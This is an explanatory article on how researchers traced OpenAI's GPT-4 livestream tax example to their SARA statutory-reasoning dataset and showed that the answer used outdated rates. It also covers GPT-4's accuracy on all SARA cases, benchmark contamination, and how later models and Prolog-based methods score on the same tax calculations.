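# Andrew Blair-Stanek's response to OpenAI's GPT-4 tax demonstration

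## The 2020 data set and the March 2023 livestream

On 14 March 2023 OpenAI launched its language model GPT-4 with a livestream in which the model calculated a married couple's income tax for 2018. Five months later Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023) wrote in *OpenAI Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?*, published in the journal Tax Notes Federal, that the example came from their own research data, that the tax figure was wrong under actual law, and that GPT-4 was unreliable on similar cases. They had built the data to measure how well AI models apply written law.

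Andrew Blair-Stanek is a law professor at the University of Maryland. Nils Holzenberger, of Télécom Paris, and Benjamin Van Durme, of Johns Hopkins University, are computer scientists. In their title, they accuse OpenAI of cribbing, but they had put the data online in 2020 for anyone to download, and they wrote that they were "delighted" to see OpenAI use it. Their long-term aim is a tool they call Shelter Check, which Congress, the tax authorities, the courts and academic researchers could use to find tax-minimisation strategies before accountants and lawyers do. It would need a model that can read a tax statute and apply it correctly.

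### How the authors built SARA

That skill is called statutory reasoning, which means applying rules written in a law to the facts of a case. In *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering*, Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2020) distinguish it from the reading tasks on which researchers usually tested language models. A model can learn much of what it needs for those tasks from patterns that recur across many texts. But a law states each rule once, and the rule holds because a legislature wrote it, so a model that misreads the rule cannot count on finding the same information elsewhere. Statutory reasoning is only one part of legal work, which also includes interpreting regulations and earlier court decisions.

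The data set, the StAtutory Reasoning Assessment (SARA), consists of statutes and cases. For the statutes, Holzenberger took nine sections of the Internal Revenue Code, the US federal tax code. They cover income tax rates (section 1), marriage and other legal statuses (sections 2 and 7703), deductions and exemptions (sections 63, 68 and 151), dependants (section 152) and the federal unemployment tax on employers (sections 3301 and 3306). He then shortened them by hand, removing highly specific provisions, such as those on the employment of sailors, and all references to sections outside the nine. He also edited out ambiguities so that every case would have one right answer. He kept the original numbering, so there are gaps where he cut text. For example, SARA has sections 63(d) and 63(f) but no section 63(e). The edited statutes run to about 16 pages.

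Those pages are still hard to read. The rules nest up to six levels deep and often refer to one another. Holzenberger and colleagues counted 62 provisions that depend on dates or periods, 55 that call for arithmetic, and 50 that contain an exception or a substitution. Section 63(f)(3) is typical. For most unmarried people, it changes "$600" to "$750" in two earlier paragraphs.

The cases are made-up stories, averaging about four sentences, and most concern two taxpayers, Alice and Bob. Holzenberger wrote 276 of them as true-or-false questions, in pairs. Each pair has one story in which a rule applies and one in which it does not. Section 7703(a)(2), for example, provides that a person legally separated under a court decree does not count as married, so a pair for that rule needs one person with such a decree and one without. The pairing also guards against lucky guessing, since a model that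 always answers "true" scores exactly 50%. A law professor vetted the stories for coherence and plausibility.

In another 100 cases, the task is to calculate how much tax someone owes. The authors made these by combining randomly chosen pairs of the earlier cases and resolving any contradictions by hand. Solving one requires using the statutes as a whole to determine who counts as married, who counts as a dependant, which deductions apply, and then which rate applies. The answers range from zero to $2,242,833, with a median of about $17,400. One of these cases, tax_case_9, is the story of Alice, Bob and their son Charlie that later appeared in OpenAI's livestream.

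### What computers could do with it in 2020

The authors first solved the data set with an old method, translating every rule and story by hand into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules. A sentence such as "Alice and Bob got married on January 24th, 1993" became four facts: that there is a marriage, that Alice is a party to it, that Bob is a party to it, and that it began on that date. The question of what Alice owes for 2017 became a query with a blank for the amount. The program answered all 376 cases correctly.

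People had done all the reading and the program only had to follow the logic, so that perfect score is evidence about the data set more than about computers. It shows that the stored answers follow from the edited statutes, with no gaps or contradictions. Holzenberger and colleagues acknowledged that the method needs experts to write the rules, that someone or something must translate each new set of facts, and that a small slip can ruin the result.

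They then tested language models available at the time, which work from the English text. The main one was BERT, released in 2018, which they tested both in its ordinary form and in a version they had trained further on court opinions. They also tested several simpler neural networks and statistical models. On the true-or-false cases, the models scored between 47% and 55%. The margin of error was about eight points, so no score was clearly different from the 50% expected from guessing.

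For the dollar amounts the authors borrowed a tolerance from tax law itself, which treats an understatement of tax as "substantial" only beyond a certain size. If *y* is the tax owed and *ŷ* the model's prediction, they computed

Δ = |*y* − *ŷ*| / max(0.1*y*, 5,000)

and counted the prediction as correct when Δ was below 1. In words, an answer passed if it missed by less than $5,000 or by less than 10% of the true tax, whichever margin was larger. This is generous. A model could put the tax at zero for someone who owed $4,000 and still get the mark. Even so, most of the models scored 20% or less and the best reached 25%. The baseline, a flat guess of $11,023 for every case, scored 20%. Since the test set held only 20 such cases, the best model beat the flat guess by a single case.

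The researchers also tested the models without the statutes. The scores barely changed, which means the models had not been using the law at all. On the dollar-amount questions, they could not have used it. BERT could take in only about 510 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, far less than 16 pages, so the researchers replaced the text of the statutes with the single word "all". The failure on the true-or-false questions is more revealing because the models did receive the relevant provision.

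Holzenberger and colleagues concluded that "straightforward application of a large-scale language model" would probably not improve the results. Less than three years later, the livestream seemed to refute this. OpenAI's presenter gave a general-purpose language model the full text and a question in plain English, and the model produced an answer to the cent.

The 2020 paper also warned that, because of the simplifications, SARA's answers are "not those that would be obtained with the current version of the IRC" (Internal Revenue Code). It added that Congress had since repealed or amended some of the original provisions, and that others had changed with inflation.

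### The livestream

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, presented the livestream, which he aimed mainly at software developers. Capelouto (2023), in *OpenAI's GPT-4 demo shows it can do some truly impressive things*, described the demonstrations that came before the tax example. GPT-4 summarised a long blog post in one sentence whose words all began with the same letter, explained why a picture of a squirrel photographing a nut was funny, and turned a sketch of a website in Brockman's notebook into working code. The tax example came last and took about three minutes. According to *Off the Beaten Tax* (2023), a Tax Notes news story from the following day, Brockman introduced it as a chore that nobody enjoys and everybody has to do.

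Brockman had prepared an instruction of the kind developers use to set a model's role before any question. It began "You are TaxGPT" and told GPT-4 to read and apply the tax code carefully and to spell out its calculations and reasoning "so anyone can verify them". He pasted what he called "about 16 pages' worth of tax code" into the conversation, followed by seven sentences of facts. Brockman presented the problem as a real tax example, but the authors later showed that both the tax code and the facts came from SARA.

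In the tax problem, Alice and Bob married in April 2012 and had a son, Charlie, in September 2017. Since Charlie's birth, he and Alice had lived in a home for which Alice paid 40% of the upkeep and Bob 60%. Bob lived separately from 2017 to 2019. The couple filed joint tax returns for those years, earned $36,991 and $41,990 in 2018, and took the standard deduction, a fixed amount that taxpayers may subtract from their income before computing the tax.

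Some of the facts are there to mislead. Under section 7703(b), a married person who lives apart from their spouse can count as unmarried, which would change the deduction. A reader has to find this rule and see that it doesn't apply to Alice, because it covers only people who file separately and pay more than half the cost of the child's home, and she does neither.

Brockman first asked for the couple's 2018 standard deduction. GPT-4 worked through the provisions, citing them as it went, and arrived at the correct figure of $24,000. Brockman then typed "Now calculate their total liability." About 25 seconds later in the recording, GPT-4 finished another step-by-step calculation, which put the amount Alice and Bob owed at $10,597.68.

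Brockman was delighted. "This model is so good at mental math," he said, in a clip that the US broadcaster NPR played that week, adding that it was far better at it than he was. He also admitted that he had failed to work out the problem himself at first, and that he understood the rules only after asking the model to spell out its reasoning and following along. He presented this as the promise of the technology, which could help people understand dense material they could not otherwise manage. Relying on the model's explanation also meant that he had learned the law from the same system whose answer he was showing off. Finally, he had GPT-4 turn its explanation into a rhyming poem.

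He gave a caution near the start of the tax example, before either answer. He said that neither GPT-4 nor he was a certified tax professional, "so you should always check with your tax adviser".

### First reactions

The livestream had 1.5 million views in its first 20 hours, according to the writer Shawn Wang, whom the web-development site CodePen quoted on its blog. By August it had more than three million. Many viewers considered the tax example the high point. The software developer Simon Willison, in *GPT-4 Developer Livestream*, found all the demonstrations fascinating, but this one "really struck" him because the model cited the parts of the tax code its calculations relied on. Adam Button, a writer for the financial news site ForexLive, saw GPT-4 as "on the path to putting millions of accountants out of work". He conceded that it could not yet fill in and submit the forms, but said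 that looked like "a trivial challenge".

Some accountants took much the same view. In issue #74 of his newsletter, *What's Next For Accounting?*, Jason Staats wrote that OpenAI had announced GPT-4 "by using it to prepare a tax return", and called this the most significant development for the profession in decades. That overstated the demonstration, in which GPT-4 computed two numbers from a paragraph of invented facts. But Staats also proposed a benchmark for comparing the tax abilities of different models, which would show how each model does on many cases instead of a single worked example.

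General news reports mostly repeated what Brockman had shown. WHYY's *What can ChatGPT maker's new AI model GPT-4 do?* reported that GPT-4 had quickly found the "proper income tax deduction". The deduction was correct, but the report did not mention the tax bill. It also quoted OpenAI's statement that the model was "still not fully reliable" and included a warning from Nello Cristianini, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Bath, against being misled by the model's fluency.

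The sceptics in the press that week mostly argued from general principles. Justin Hughes, a tax attorney and accountant quoted in Tax Notes, looked forward to the first Tax Court case in which someone offered "I relied on ChatGPT" as a defence against penalties. In *Here's what the latest version of ChatGPT gets right — and wrong*, NPR's science correspondent, Geoff Brumfiel, reported that Eno Reyes, of the AI company Hugging Face, thought using GPT to do one's taxes would be a very bad idea. Reyes explained that such systems predict the next word from the words they have seen and have no real sense of what is factual, so their errors can be subtle and hard to spot. As reported, neither Hughes nor Reyes addressed the figure of $10,597.68.

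One company, the tax-software firm Blue J, did check GPT-4's answer. Within days of the livestream, it wrote in *Unlocking the Power of AI* that the deduction was right but the tax bill was wrong. Blue J was about to offer a rival research tool for tax practitioners, so it had a commercial interest in finding fault, but anyone with the tax code could repeat its calculation. Later that spring, Robert Weinberger's *Will Artificial Intelligence Be Able to Prepare Our Tax Returns?*, a generally cautious article for the Tax Policy Center, still cited the video as showing that GPT-4 could do simple tax calculations.

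## Why the answer was wrong and where the example came from

GPT-4's arithmetic in the livestream was correct. Alice and Bob's incomes of $36,991 and $41,990 add up to $78,981, and subtracting the $24,000 standard deduction leaves a taxable income of $54,981. GPT-4 used that figure, as a human tax preparer would, but applied a table of tax rates that had not been in effect since the end of 2017.

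### The tax under the old rates and the new

The United States taxes income in bands, with a higher rate on each successive band. Section 1(a) of the tax code has a table of bands for married couples who file jointly. In the text that Tax Notes publishes, the tax is 15% of taxable income up to $36,900. For income between $36,900 and $89,150, it is $5,535 (15% of $36,900) plus 28% of the amount over $36,900. These rates date from the Clinton presidency. The Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017 replaced them from 2018 with a new table further down, in section 1(j), but left the old table in place, so someone who reads section 1 from the top sees the outdated table first.

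The two tables give these results for Alice and Bob:

| Step | Old rates, section 1(a) | Rates for 2018, section 1(j) |
|---|---|---|
| Taxable income | $54,981 | $54,981 |
| Fixed amount | $5,535 on the first $36,900 | $1,905 on the first $19,050 |
| Income above that | $18,081 | $35,931 |
| Rate on the excess | 28% | 12% |
| Tax on the excess | $5,062.68 | $4,311.72 |
| Total tax | $10,597.68 | $6,216.72 |

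GPT-4's answer was $4,380.96, or about 70%, too high, a difference of nearly three weeks of the couple's combined income. The Congressional Research Service gives the same 2018 bands as the right-hand column. It lists no 28% rate for that year, so a viewer who knew the current rates could have spotted the problem from the 28% rate alone.

Even $6,216.72 may be more than the couple would have paid, because parents can also claim a child tax credit, which reduces the tax itself instead of the income. SARA's nine sections do not include the credit, and neither Blue J nor Blair-Stanek and his co-authors applied it in their corrections. According to *Get Ready for Taxes*, a guide from the IRS, the US tax authority, the credit rose to $2,000 for each child under 17 who is the taxpayer's dependant, lives with the taxpayer for more than half the year and has a valid Social Security number. For joint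 filers it begins to shrink only at an income of $400,000, according to the IRS's *What's new with the child tax credit after tax reform*. Charlie turned one in 2018 and lived with his mother. The case does not mention a Social Security number, but if he had one, the final bill would have been $4,216.72, and GPT-4's figure is about two and a half times that.

### Who noticed the error

Blue J corrected the answer to $6,216.72 within the week, using the calculation in the right-hand column. GPT-4 had cited section 1(a)(2) as the source of its rates, which made the answer easier to check, and Blue J gave it credit for that. To that extent, Brockman's instruction to spell out the reasoning worked.

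Blue J was less accurate about the cause. It wrote that GPT-4 had "overlooked" section 1(j), and that an experienced tax professional would have known to keep reading. But Blue J had assumed the 16 pages came from the real tax code. As the authors later showed, section 1(j) was missing from the text Brockman pasted in, so GPT-4 could not have found it by reading further. One can still fault the model a little. The pasted text included a special standard deduction for 2018 to 2025, and a careful preparer might have asked whether the rates had also changed in those years. GPT-4 gave its total as the couple's tax for 2018 without raising that question.

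The error reached the professional press in May. *Four Tax Questions for ChatGPT and Other Language Models* (Zhang, 2023) mainly tested three chatbots on tax questions, such as whether the seller of a Picasso can defer tax by exchanging it for similar property. It also discussed what Zhang, a tax lawyer, called "a significant mistake" in the livestream. Zhang's correction differs from Blue J's. The abstract gives the couple's true liability as $9,255, which is $1,343 below GPT-4's figure, but does not show the calculation. The correct liability is $6,216.72, which comes from applying the 2018 rates to a taxable income of $54,981.

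Zhang published a follow-up in June. Blair-Stanek and colleagues cite it in their August article to support their statement that OpenAI's number was wrong, but they give the correct tax as $6,216.72, the same figure as Blue J. Tax specialists already knew about the error by then. Blair-Stanek and colleagues added an explanation of where the example had come from and why the model had used the wrong table.

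### How the authors traced the text

They first noted that the seven sentences Brockman pasted in match tax_case_9 in every word, number and punctuation mark. The pasted text also begins with a percent sign, which has no meaning in an English paragraph. SARA stores each case as a Prolog file, and in Prolog a percent sign at the start of a line marks it as a comment for human readers, which the computer skips. The story of Alice, Bob and Charlie is a comment on the second line of the file, and whoever copied that line included the percent sign.

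The statutes left a different kind of trace. As Brockman scrolled through the pasted text, several gaps in the numbering appeared on the screen. Blair-Stanek and colleagues list them with the minute and second at which each one appears:

- In section 63(c), on the standard deduction, paragraph (3) is followed directly by paragraph (5).
- Section 63(c)(6) has subparagraphs (A), (B) and (D) but no (C).
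- Section 3306(b), on the federal unemployment tax, jumps from paragraph (2) to paragraph (7).

Holzenberger had cut every one of the missing passages. A single gap would prove little, since a repeal can leave a gap in a law's numbering, but it is very hard to see how several gaps could match his cuts unless the text came from his edited version.

The unemployment tax has no bearing on what Alice and Bob owe in tax_case_9, so its presence also suggests that someone pasted in the whole of SARA rather than picking out the parts of the tax code needed for this couple. SARA runs to about 16 pages, the length that Brockman gave.

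The data set and the recording are both online, so anyone can repeat the comparison. The evidence leaves no reasonable doubt that the text came from SARA. It does not show who at OpenAI chose the example, or whether Brockman knew where it came from when he presented it as a real tax problem.

### Why the model used the wrong rates

Holzenberger had reduced section 1 to subsections (a) to (d), which contain the old rates, and had cut section 1(j). But he had kept section 63(c)(7), the part of the 2017 act that raised the standard deduction. The text given to GPT-4 therefore combined the 2018 deduction with the pre-2018 rates, which never applied to the same tax year. This is why GPT-4's first answer in the livestream was right and its second was wrong.

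Blair-Stanek and colleagues tested this explanation by repeating the demonstration. They used the version of GPT-4 dated 14 March 2023, the day of the livestream, and gave it the same "TaxGPT" instruction, SARA's nine statutes, the facts of tax_case_9 and Brockman's request to calculate the total liability. GPT-4's answers to the same question can vary, so they ran the test three times. It gave $10,597.68 every time.

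They then put section 1(j) back into the statutes and changed nothing else. GPT-4 used the new rates for 2018 instead of those in section 1(a), and it correctly calculated the tax as $6,216.72. The authors do not say how many times they ran this version, but a model is unlikely to get the figure right to the cent by luck, so the result is strong evidence that the missing subsection caused the error.

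In the re-run, GPT-4 seems to have worked from the text it was given, at least on this case, rather than from memory. SARA had been online since 2020, so the model could have seen tax_case_9 and its stored answer during training. But if it had only been repeating that answer, adding section 1(j) should not have changed its output. It also could not have learned the new figure from Blue J, whose correction came out after this version of the model.

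The livestream's error was unusual because GPT-4 correctly applied the rules it was given. Its answer was wrong only as a statement of the federal tax a couple owed for 2018, which is how Brockman presented it. The people who prepared the demonstration had given the model an abridged law and treated it as the real one.

The complete tax code would have been enough for this question only because it concerned 2018, when the bands in section 1(j) applied exactly as Congress had written them. The IRS adjusts the bands for inflation each year and publishes the new figures outside the code. Blue J pointed out that someone preparing a 2022 return would also need the IRS document with that year's figures.

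### Why the answer looked right

The authors also suggest why nobody at OpenAI caught the mistake. The file containing the facts that Brockman used also gives the answer to the case, $10,598, on line 5, three lines below those facts. SARA rounds to the nearest dollar and GPT-4 calculated to the cent, so $10,597.68 would have looked like a perfect match. The stored answer is correct under SARA's edited statutes, but it is not the tax that a real couple would have owed.

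Blair-Stanek and colleagues infer that OpenAI thought GPT-4's answer was correct because it matched the answer in the file the facts came from. They first write that the match "appears to be" the reason, but in their conclusion they present this as fact. Their evidence shows that the file contained the answer, but not that anyone compared the two numbers.

Tax Notes reported Brockman's admission that he understood the problem only by following the model's reasoning. This is consistent with the inference but doesn't prove it. He would have needed another way to tell whether the answer was right, and a stored answer would provide one. But he may also have found the explanation convincing and checked nothing. Either way, it seems that nobody compared the result with the actual 2018 rates, which would have exposed the error within minutes. The August article includes no comment from OpenAI.

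### Whether "cribbed" is fair

To crib is to copy someone's work without giving credit, and the word often suggests cheating at school. Blair-Stanek and his coauthors use it only in their title. In the article they write more neutrally that OpenAI "used" their case word for word and described it as a real tax example.

The word is unfair if it implies that OpenAI took something it had no right to take. Blair-Stanek and his two co-authors had published SARA so that others could train and test models on it, and they note that OpenAI was free to use it without involving them. Hazy Research's *sara numeric*, a page from a Stanford University group that describes SARA's 100 tax calculations, lists the data under the MIT licence, which allows almost any reuse as long as the copyright notice stays with the copies. The co-authors also seem sincere in calling themselves "delighted", because their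 Shelter Check project depends on models that can do this kind of reasoning. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025), a later paper by two of the three and a colleague, mentions the livestream without complaint, as a sign of the data set's standing.

Readers could also wrongly take the word to mean that GPT-4 was given the answer. Brockman pasted in the facts from line 2 of the file, and nothing suggests that he included line 5.

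However, "cribbed" is reasonable as a complaint about credit. OpenAI showed an audience of millions a problem that other people had written, and called it a real tax example. The authors had to identify its source from a percent sign and some missing paragraph numbers. Naming SARA would also have helped viewers who looked it up, because the 2020 paper has a warning on its second page that the answers do not hold under the actual tax code.

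## The authors' test of GPT-4 on all 376 cases

After explaining one wrong answer, Blair-Stanek and colleagues tested GPT-4 on all 376 SARA cases to measure how often it gets such cases right. They used the version OpenAI had shown, which developers call gpt-4-0314. Each prompt contained the livestream's instruction, all nine edited statutes, and the facts and question of the case. They marked the answers against SARA's answer key, so the test measured whether GPT-4 could apply the statutes it was given, whether or not they were still in force.

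The authors set the model's temperature to 0 for the true-or-false cases. A language model assigns a probability to each word that could come next. According to *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), a paper on the legal errors of language models, a higher temperature makes the candidate responses more equally likely and the output more random. At 0 the model takes the most probable word each time, so repeating the test should give much the same answers. The authors write only that they ran the 100 tax calculations "in the same manner as the livestream". They had used a temperature of 1 to reproduce the livestream, so it is unclear which setting applies to the calculations.

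### The true-or-false cases

GPT-4 answered 186 of the 276 true-or-false cases correctly, or 67%, where coin flips would average 50%. The gap is too large to be luck. But solving only 35% of the cases and guessing at the rest would give about the same score.

The authors print one of the 90 wrong answers in full. Alice and Bob have been married since February 2015, Bob has no income for that year, and they file jointly. The question is whether Alice can receive an exemption for Bob under section 151(b). A personal exemption is a fixed amount that taxpayers subtract from their income for themselves and certain family members. Section 151(b) allows an additional one for a spouse only if the couple do not file jointly, the spouse has no gross income, and the spouse is not someone else's dependant. Alice and Bob file jointly, so the correct answer is "false".

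GPT-4 answered "true" on the grounds that the two are married and file jointly and that Bob has no income. The statute allows the exemption "if a joint return is not made". GPT-4 missed the "not", so it treated the joint return, the one fact that rules out the exemption, as a reason to grant it. The official U.S. Code (2012) has the same wording, so the authors' editing did not cause the error.

This mistake might have cost the couple nothing on a real return. Under the Treasury's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), a joint return has two taxpayers and therefore two exemptions, one for each spouse. Bob gets his exemption as a taxpayer, and Alice cannot claim another for him. Someone who knows roughly how joint returns work could therefore find GPT-4's answer plausible. But the question was about section 151(b), which does not give Alice that exemption.

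### The 100 tax calculations

GPT-4 did not answer two of the 100 calculation cases, responding that more information was needed. Of its 98 answers, 76 were within 10% of the correct tax, 46 were within 1%, and 31 were within a dollar. One of those 31 was tax_case_9, the case from the livestream.

The authors call this "modestly well". In 2020 the best model they tested got five of 20 cases right under a looser tolerance, so GPT-4 did far better than anything they had seen then. It was still poor at tax preparation. On a tax bill of $17,400, about the median in SARA, an answer can be wrong by more than $1,700 and still fall within 10%.

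For the 22 answers that missed by 10% or more, the authors read through GPT-4's reasoning to find out what had gone wrong. Sixteen contained one error, four contained two, and two contained three. None of these 30 errors was in the arithmetic. GPT-4 had misread the statutes every time, most often in these ways:

- In ten cases, it read section 151 as allowing no personal exemption for years between 2010 and 2017. The statute reduces the exemption to zero only for 2018 to 2025.
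- In seven cases, it took the wrong standard deduction from section 63 for the taxpayer's filing status and year.
- In two cases, it ignored the federal unemployment tax, although Alice was clearly paying wages subject to it.

The authors give no such breakdown for the 45 answers that were off by more than a dollar but less than 10%, so some of those may have been arithmetic slips.

The mistake about exemptions is almost the reverse of the one in the livestream. In these ten cases GPT-4 applied a rule for 2018 onwards to earlier years, even though the text gave the right dates.

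The article therefore shows that GPT-4 correctly applied outdated text in the livestream but often misread complete, unambiguous text in the data set. The 22 large errors in the data set were the model's fault, because no missing subsection explains them.

Later work by the same authors suggests one possible reason for the misreadings. In *BLT*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2024) tested whether models could do simple look-ups in legal text, such as quoting a particular subsection or finding where a term is defined. GPT-4 averaged 92.5% on the shortest version of the test but only 70.6% on a version designed for about twice as much text. A model that sometimes looks in the wrong place will sometimes apply the wrong rule, and it has many chances to do so in 16 pages of nested statutes.

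### What a single demonstration can show

According to Blair-Stanek and colleagues, Brockman proclaimed in the livestream that GPT-4 can "do taxes". Capelouto listed the tax example among the evidence that GPT-4 "is able to analyze dense passages of text". Both are general claims about the model's abilities, but the tax evidence for them came from one couple's return.

The authors write that GPT-4's performance on tax_case_9 seems "not representative", because the model came within a dollar of the correct answer on fewer than a third of the cases. One success is weak evidence of high accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time is only about three times as likely to answer a randomly chosen case correctly as one that is right 31% of the time.

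Even that assumes nobody chose the case because the model had already solved it. Someone who privately tried six cases on the weaker model would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one it solved. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, but the audience of a demonstration usually cannot tell.

The authors also argue that OpenAI trusted the livestream's answer because it matched SARA's answer key. More generally, though the authors don't say this, a match shows that an answer is correct only under the key's assumptions. The same limit applies to their own test. They count tax_case_9 among GPT-4's 31 successes, although the same answer was wrong for a real couple in 2018. That is reasonable in a test of reading, but it means that the 31% doesn't measure how often GPT-4 would have got real tax bills right.

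The authors also leave readers to infer that a viewer without expertise cannot see this kind of error. GPT-4's answer about section 151(b) is wrong even though it cites the right subsection and repeats the facts accurately. Willison was struck by how GPT-4 cited the tax code in the livestream, but such citations make an answer easier to check only for someone who reads the provision closely enough to notice a "not".

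OpenAI's single demonstration was enough to prove that GPT-4 could correctly apply a long statute to a paragraph of facts, which no model in the 2020 tests could do. The authors call GPT-4 "a remarkable model" and its results "a large advance over what we thought possible". OpenAI also published broader evidence. Tax Notes reported that GPT-4 had reached the 88th percentile on the LSAT, the US law school admission test, up from the 40th for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. An exam with many questions is better evidence of reliability than one worked example, although the LSAT does not test tax.

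Brockman had also told viewers to check with a tax adviser. The authors end their article by quoting him and adding "Wise advice." His warning covered the risk of a mistake by the model but left out that the law on the screen was a simplified version.

### The limits of the authors' test

The authors presented the cases to GPT-4 in only one way, and their earlier work shows that presentation can greatly affect a model's score. In *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023) tested GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, on 100 of SARA's true-or-false cases, presented in ten ways. Its score ranged from 38% to 71%. Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" raised the score from 48% to 60% in one setup and lowered it from 71% to 65% in another.

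GPT-3's best score was thus higher than the 67% that GPT-4 achieved a few months later. The comparison is unfair because GPT-3 received only the most relevant section of the statutes, while GPT-4 received all nine and had to find the relevant parts. But it suggests that GPT-4 might have done better with a different prompt, and that the 67% reflects both the model and the livestream's method of prompting it.

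The authors also report only one answer per case. Even at temperature 0, a model can answer the same question differently each time, perhaps because its provider spreads the work over many computers that round numbers slightly differently. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, asked three later models which side should win each of 500 legal disputes, repeating every question 20 times at temperature 0. Claude 3.5's answer changed at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o's on 43% and Gemini 1.5's on 50.4%. Those disputes came from cases that had divided the judges, while SARA's questions have clear answers, so GPT-4 was probably more consistent on SARA than these models were on the disputes. A second run would still have changed some of its answers, though probably not the overall result.

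### Whether GPT-4 had seen the cases before

SARA is publicly available, so its questions or answers may appear in a model's training data, a problem called contamination. Developers train language models on vast amounts of text from the internet, and a model trained on a case may reproduce the answer without working it out.

The effect on scores can be large. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers trained one copy of a small model on ordinary examples and another on a mix that included the questions from six tests. The second copy scored 10.8 percentage points higher on those tests on average. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that a model from the Chinese company Baidu could write out 96% of the problems in a well-known programming test, along with the reference solutions. When the researchers marked every such leaked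 question as wrong, the model's average over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6. This correction is harsh, since the model might have solved some of those questions unaided.

Contamination normally raises a score, so if GPT-4 had seen SARA during training, its real ability was probably lower than the results suggest. That would weaken the authors' praise of the model more than their criticism, because GPT-4 made its errors even with any such help. The re-run with section 1(j) is good evidence that GPT-4 was not just repeating a memorized answer on tax_case_9, but the authors report no similar check for the other 375 cases.

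The authors had earlier checked whether SARA was in GPT-3's training data. When they asked GPT-3 what SARA was, it described a multiple-choice test for law students, which as far as they know does not exist. When they showed it 20 of the cases and asked where they came from, it never named SARA. This is weak evidence that SARA was not in the training data, since a model can learn a text without being able to name its source. The scores without the statutes are better evidence. GPT-3 got only between 38% and 57% of the cases right, roughly what guessing would give, and it should have done better if it had memorised the answers.

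But GPT-3 knew some of the real tax code. It could identify eight of SARA's nine sections from their text alone, and when the authors left out the statutes, it cited provisions from memory, sometimes wrongly. To test how well GPT-3 could read statutes it had not memorized, the authors wrote a program that generated statutes about things that do not exist. In one of them, a "rolang" means any "soultratessly" or any "parkinse". Section 1001(b) then defines a soultratessly as any "oxideney" or "chastiles", and section 1001(c) defines a parkinse as any "portle" or "frestes". The authors told GPT-3 that Alexis is a portle and asked whether section 1001(b) applies to her. GPT-3 concluded that it does, which is wrong because portles come under section 1001(c).

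GPT-3 correctly answered 78% of 1,000 questions about statutes as simple as this one, where guessing would give 50%. With four alternatives in each definition instead of two, its accuracy fell to 69%. It did about equally well when the authors rewrote the same definitions as numbered sentences, so the legal layout was not the obstacle. In nearly all of its mistakes, as in the one about Alexis, it applied a rule that did not apply.

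GPT-3 did much better with two worked examples in the prompt. It answered all 1,000 questions about the simplest statutes correctly, but only 81% of those about the most complex ones, which were still far simpler than much of the real tax code. The authors cite the experiment to explain why GPT-4's misreadings "do not surprise us". It supports their point only indirectly, because the August article reports no test of GPT-4 on invented statutes.

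In *Reasoners or Translators?*, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) tested newer models for signs that they had seen SARA. They showed each model an original SARA case among reworded versions and asked it to pick the original. After correcting for guesswork, they put contamination at 25% to 29% for GPT-4o, released in 2024, and at 90% to 92% for the much newer Gemini 3 Pro. These figures do not prove memorisation, because a capable model might also recognise the original by noticing that the machine-written alternatives read differently. But most of the newer models also did worse at calculating tax when the researchers changed the numbers in the cases, as one would expect if the models had partly relied on memory. The researchers did not test the original GPT-4, so it remains unknown how much earlier exposure to SARA helped it in 2023.

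## How later models have done, 2025 to 2026

In 2023 GPT-4 got 31 of SARA's 100 tax calculations right to within a dollar. Researchers have since tested newer models on the same cases, and some have moved on to full tax returns, which are closer to what people usually mean by doing taxes.

### The same 100 calculations

Jurayj and colleagues set up their test much like the livestream, and the models had to answer without tools. An answer counted only if it matched the answer key to the nearest dollar. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 got 48 of the 100 cases right and its o3 got 56. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 got 74, and OpenAI's GPT-5 got 76. Contamination may have raised these scores.

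Much of the improvement came from training models to reason at length before they answer. DeepSeek-R1, which had such training, shares its base model with DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model that got only 22 cases right. But even GPT-5 got about one tax bill in four wrong.

The researchers also tried having the model write a Prolog program that encodes the relevant statutes and the facts. A separate piece of software, called a solver, then runs the program to calculate the tax. If the program crashes or takes more than ten seconds, the system gives no answer. With this method, o3 got 75 cases right and 15 wrong, and left 10 unanswered.

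An auditor can also inspect the program. The solver's result always follows from it, while a model's written explanation may not reflect how the model reached its figure. But the solver cannot check whether the program states the law and the facts correctly, so a program that runs without errors can still give the wrong tax.

To compare the methods, Jurayj and colleagues estimated what each would cost a taxpayer:

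- If the system overstates the tax, the cost is the amount overpaid.
- If it understates the tax by more than $5,000 and by more than 10% of the true amount, the cost is 20% of the shortfall, which is the penalty in the tax code.
- A smaller understatement costs nothing.
- If the system gives no answer, the cost is $270, the IRS's estimate of what the average American spends on filing.

Under these rules, GPT-4's answer in the livestream would have cost Alice and Bob $4,380.96, the full amount of the overstatement, while an answer too low by the same amount would have cost them nothing.

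| Model and method | Right | Wrong | No answer | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, direct answer | 48 | 52 | 0 | $532.84 |
| o3, direct answer | 56 | 44 | 0 | $6,431.84 |
| DeepSeek-R1, direct answer | 74 | 26 | 0 | $304.29 |
| GPT-5, direct answer | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299.11 |
| o3, writes whole program | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47.43 |
| GPT-5, writes whole program | 53 | 13 | 34 | $122.72 |
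| GPT-4.1, hand-translated statutes | 87 | 8 | 5 | $247.99 |
| GPT-5, hand-translated statutes | 86 | 9 | 5 | $15.78 |

Three-quarters of GPT-5's direct answers were right, but they still cost more on average than the $270 of ordinary filing. Its programs produced far fewer right answers but cost less than half as much, because a program that fails to run costs less than a large mistake. o3's direct answers cost the most of any in the table. Its 44 wrong answers averaged about $14,600 each, so some must have been very far off.

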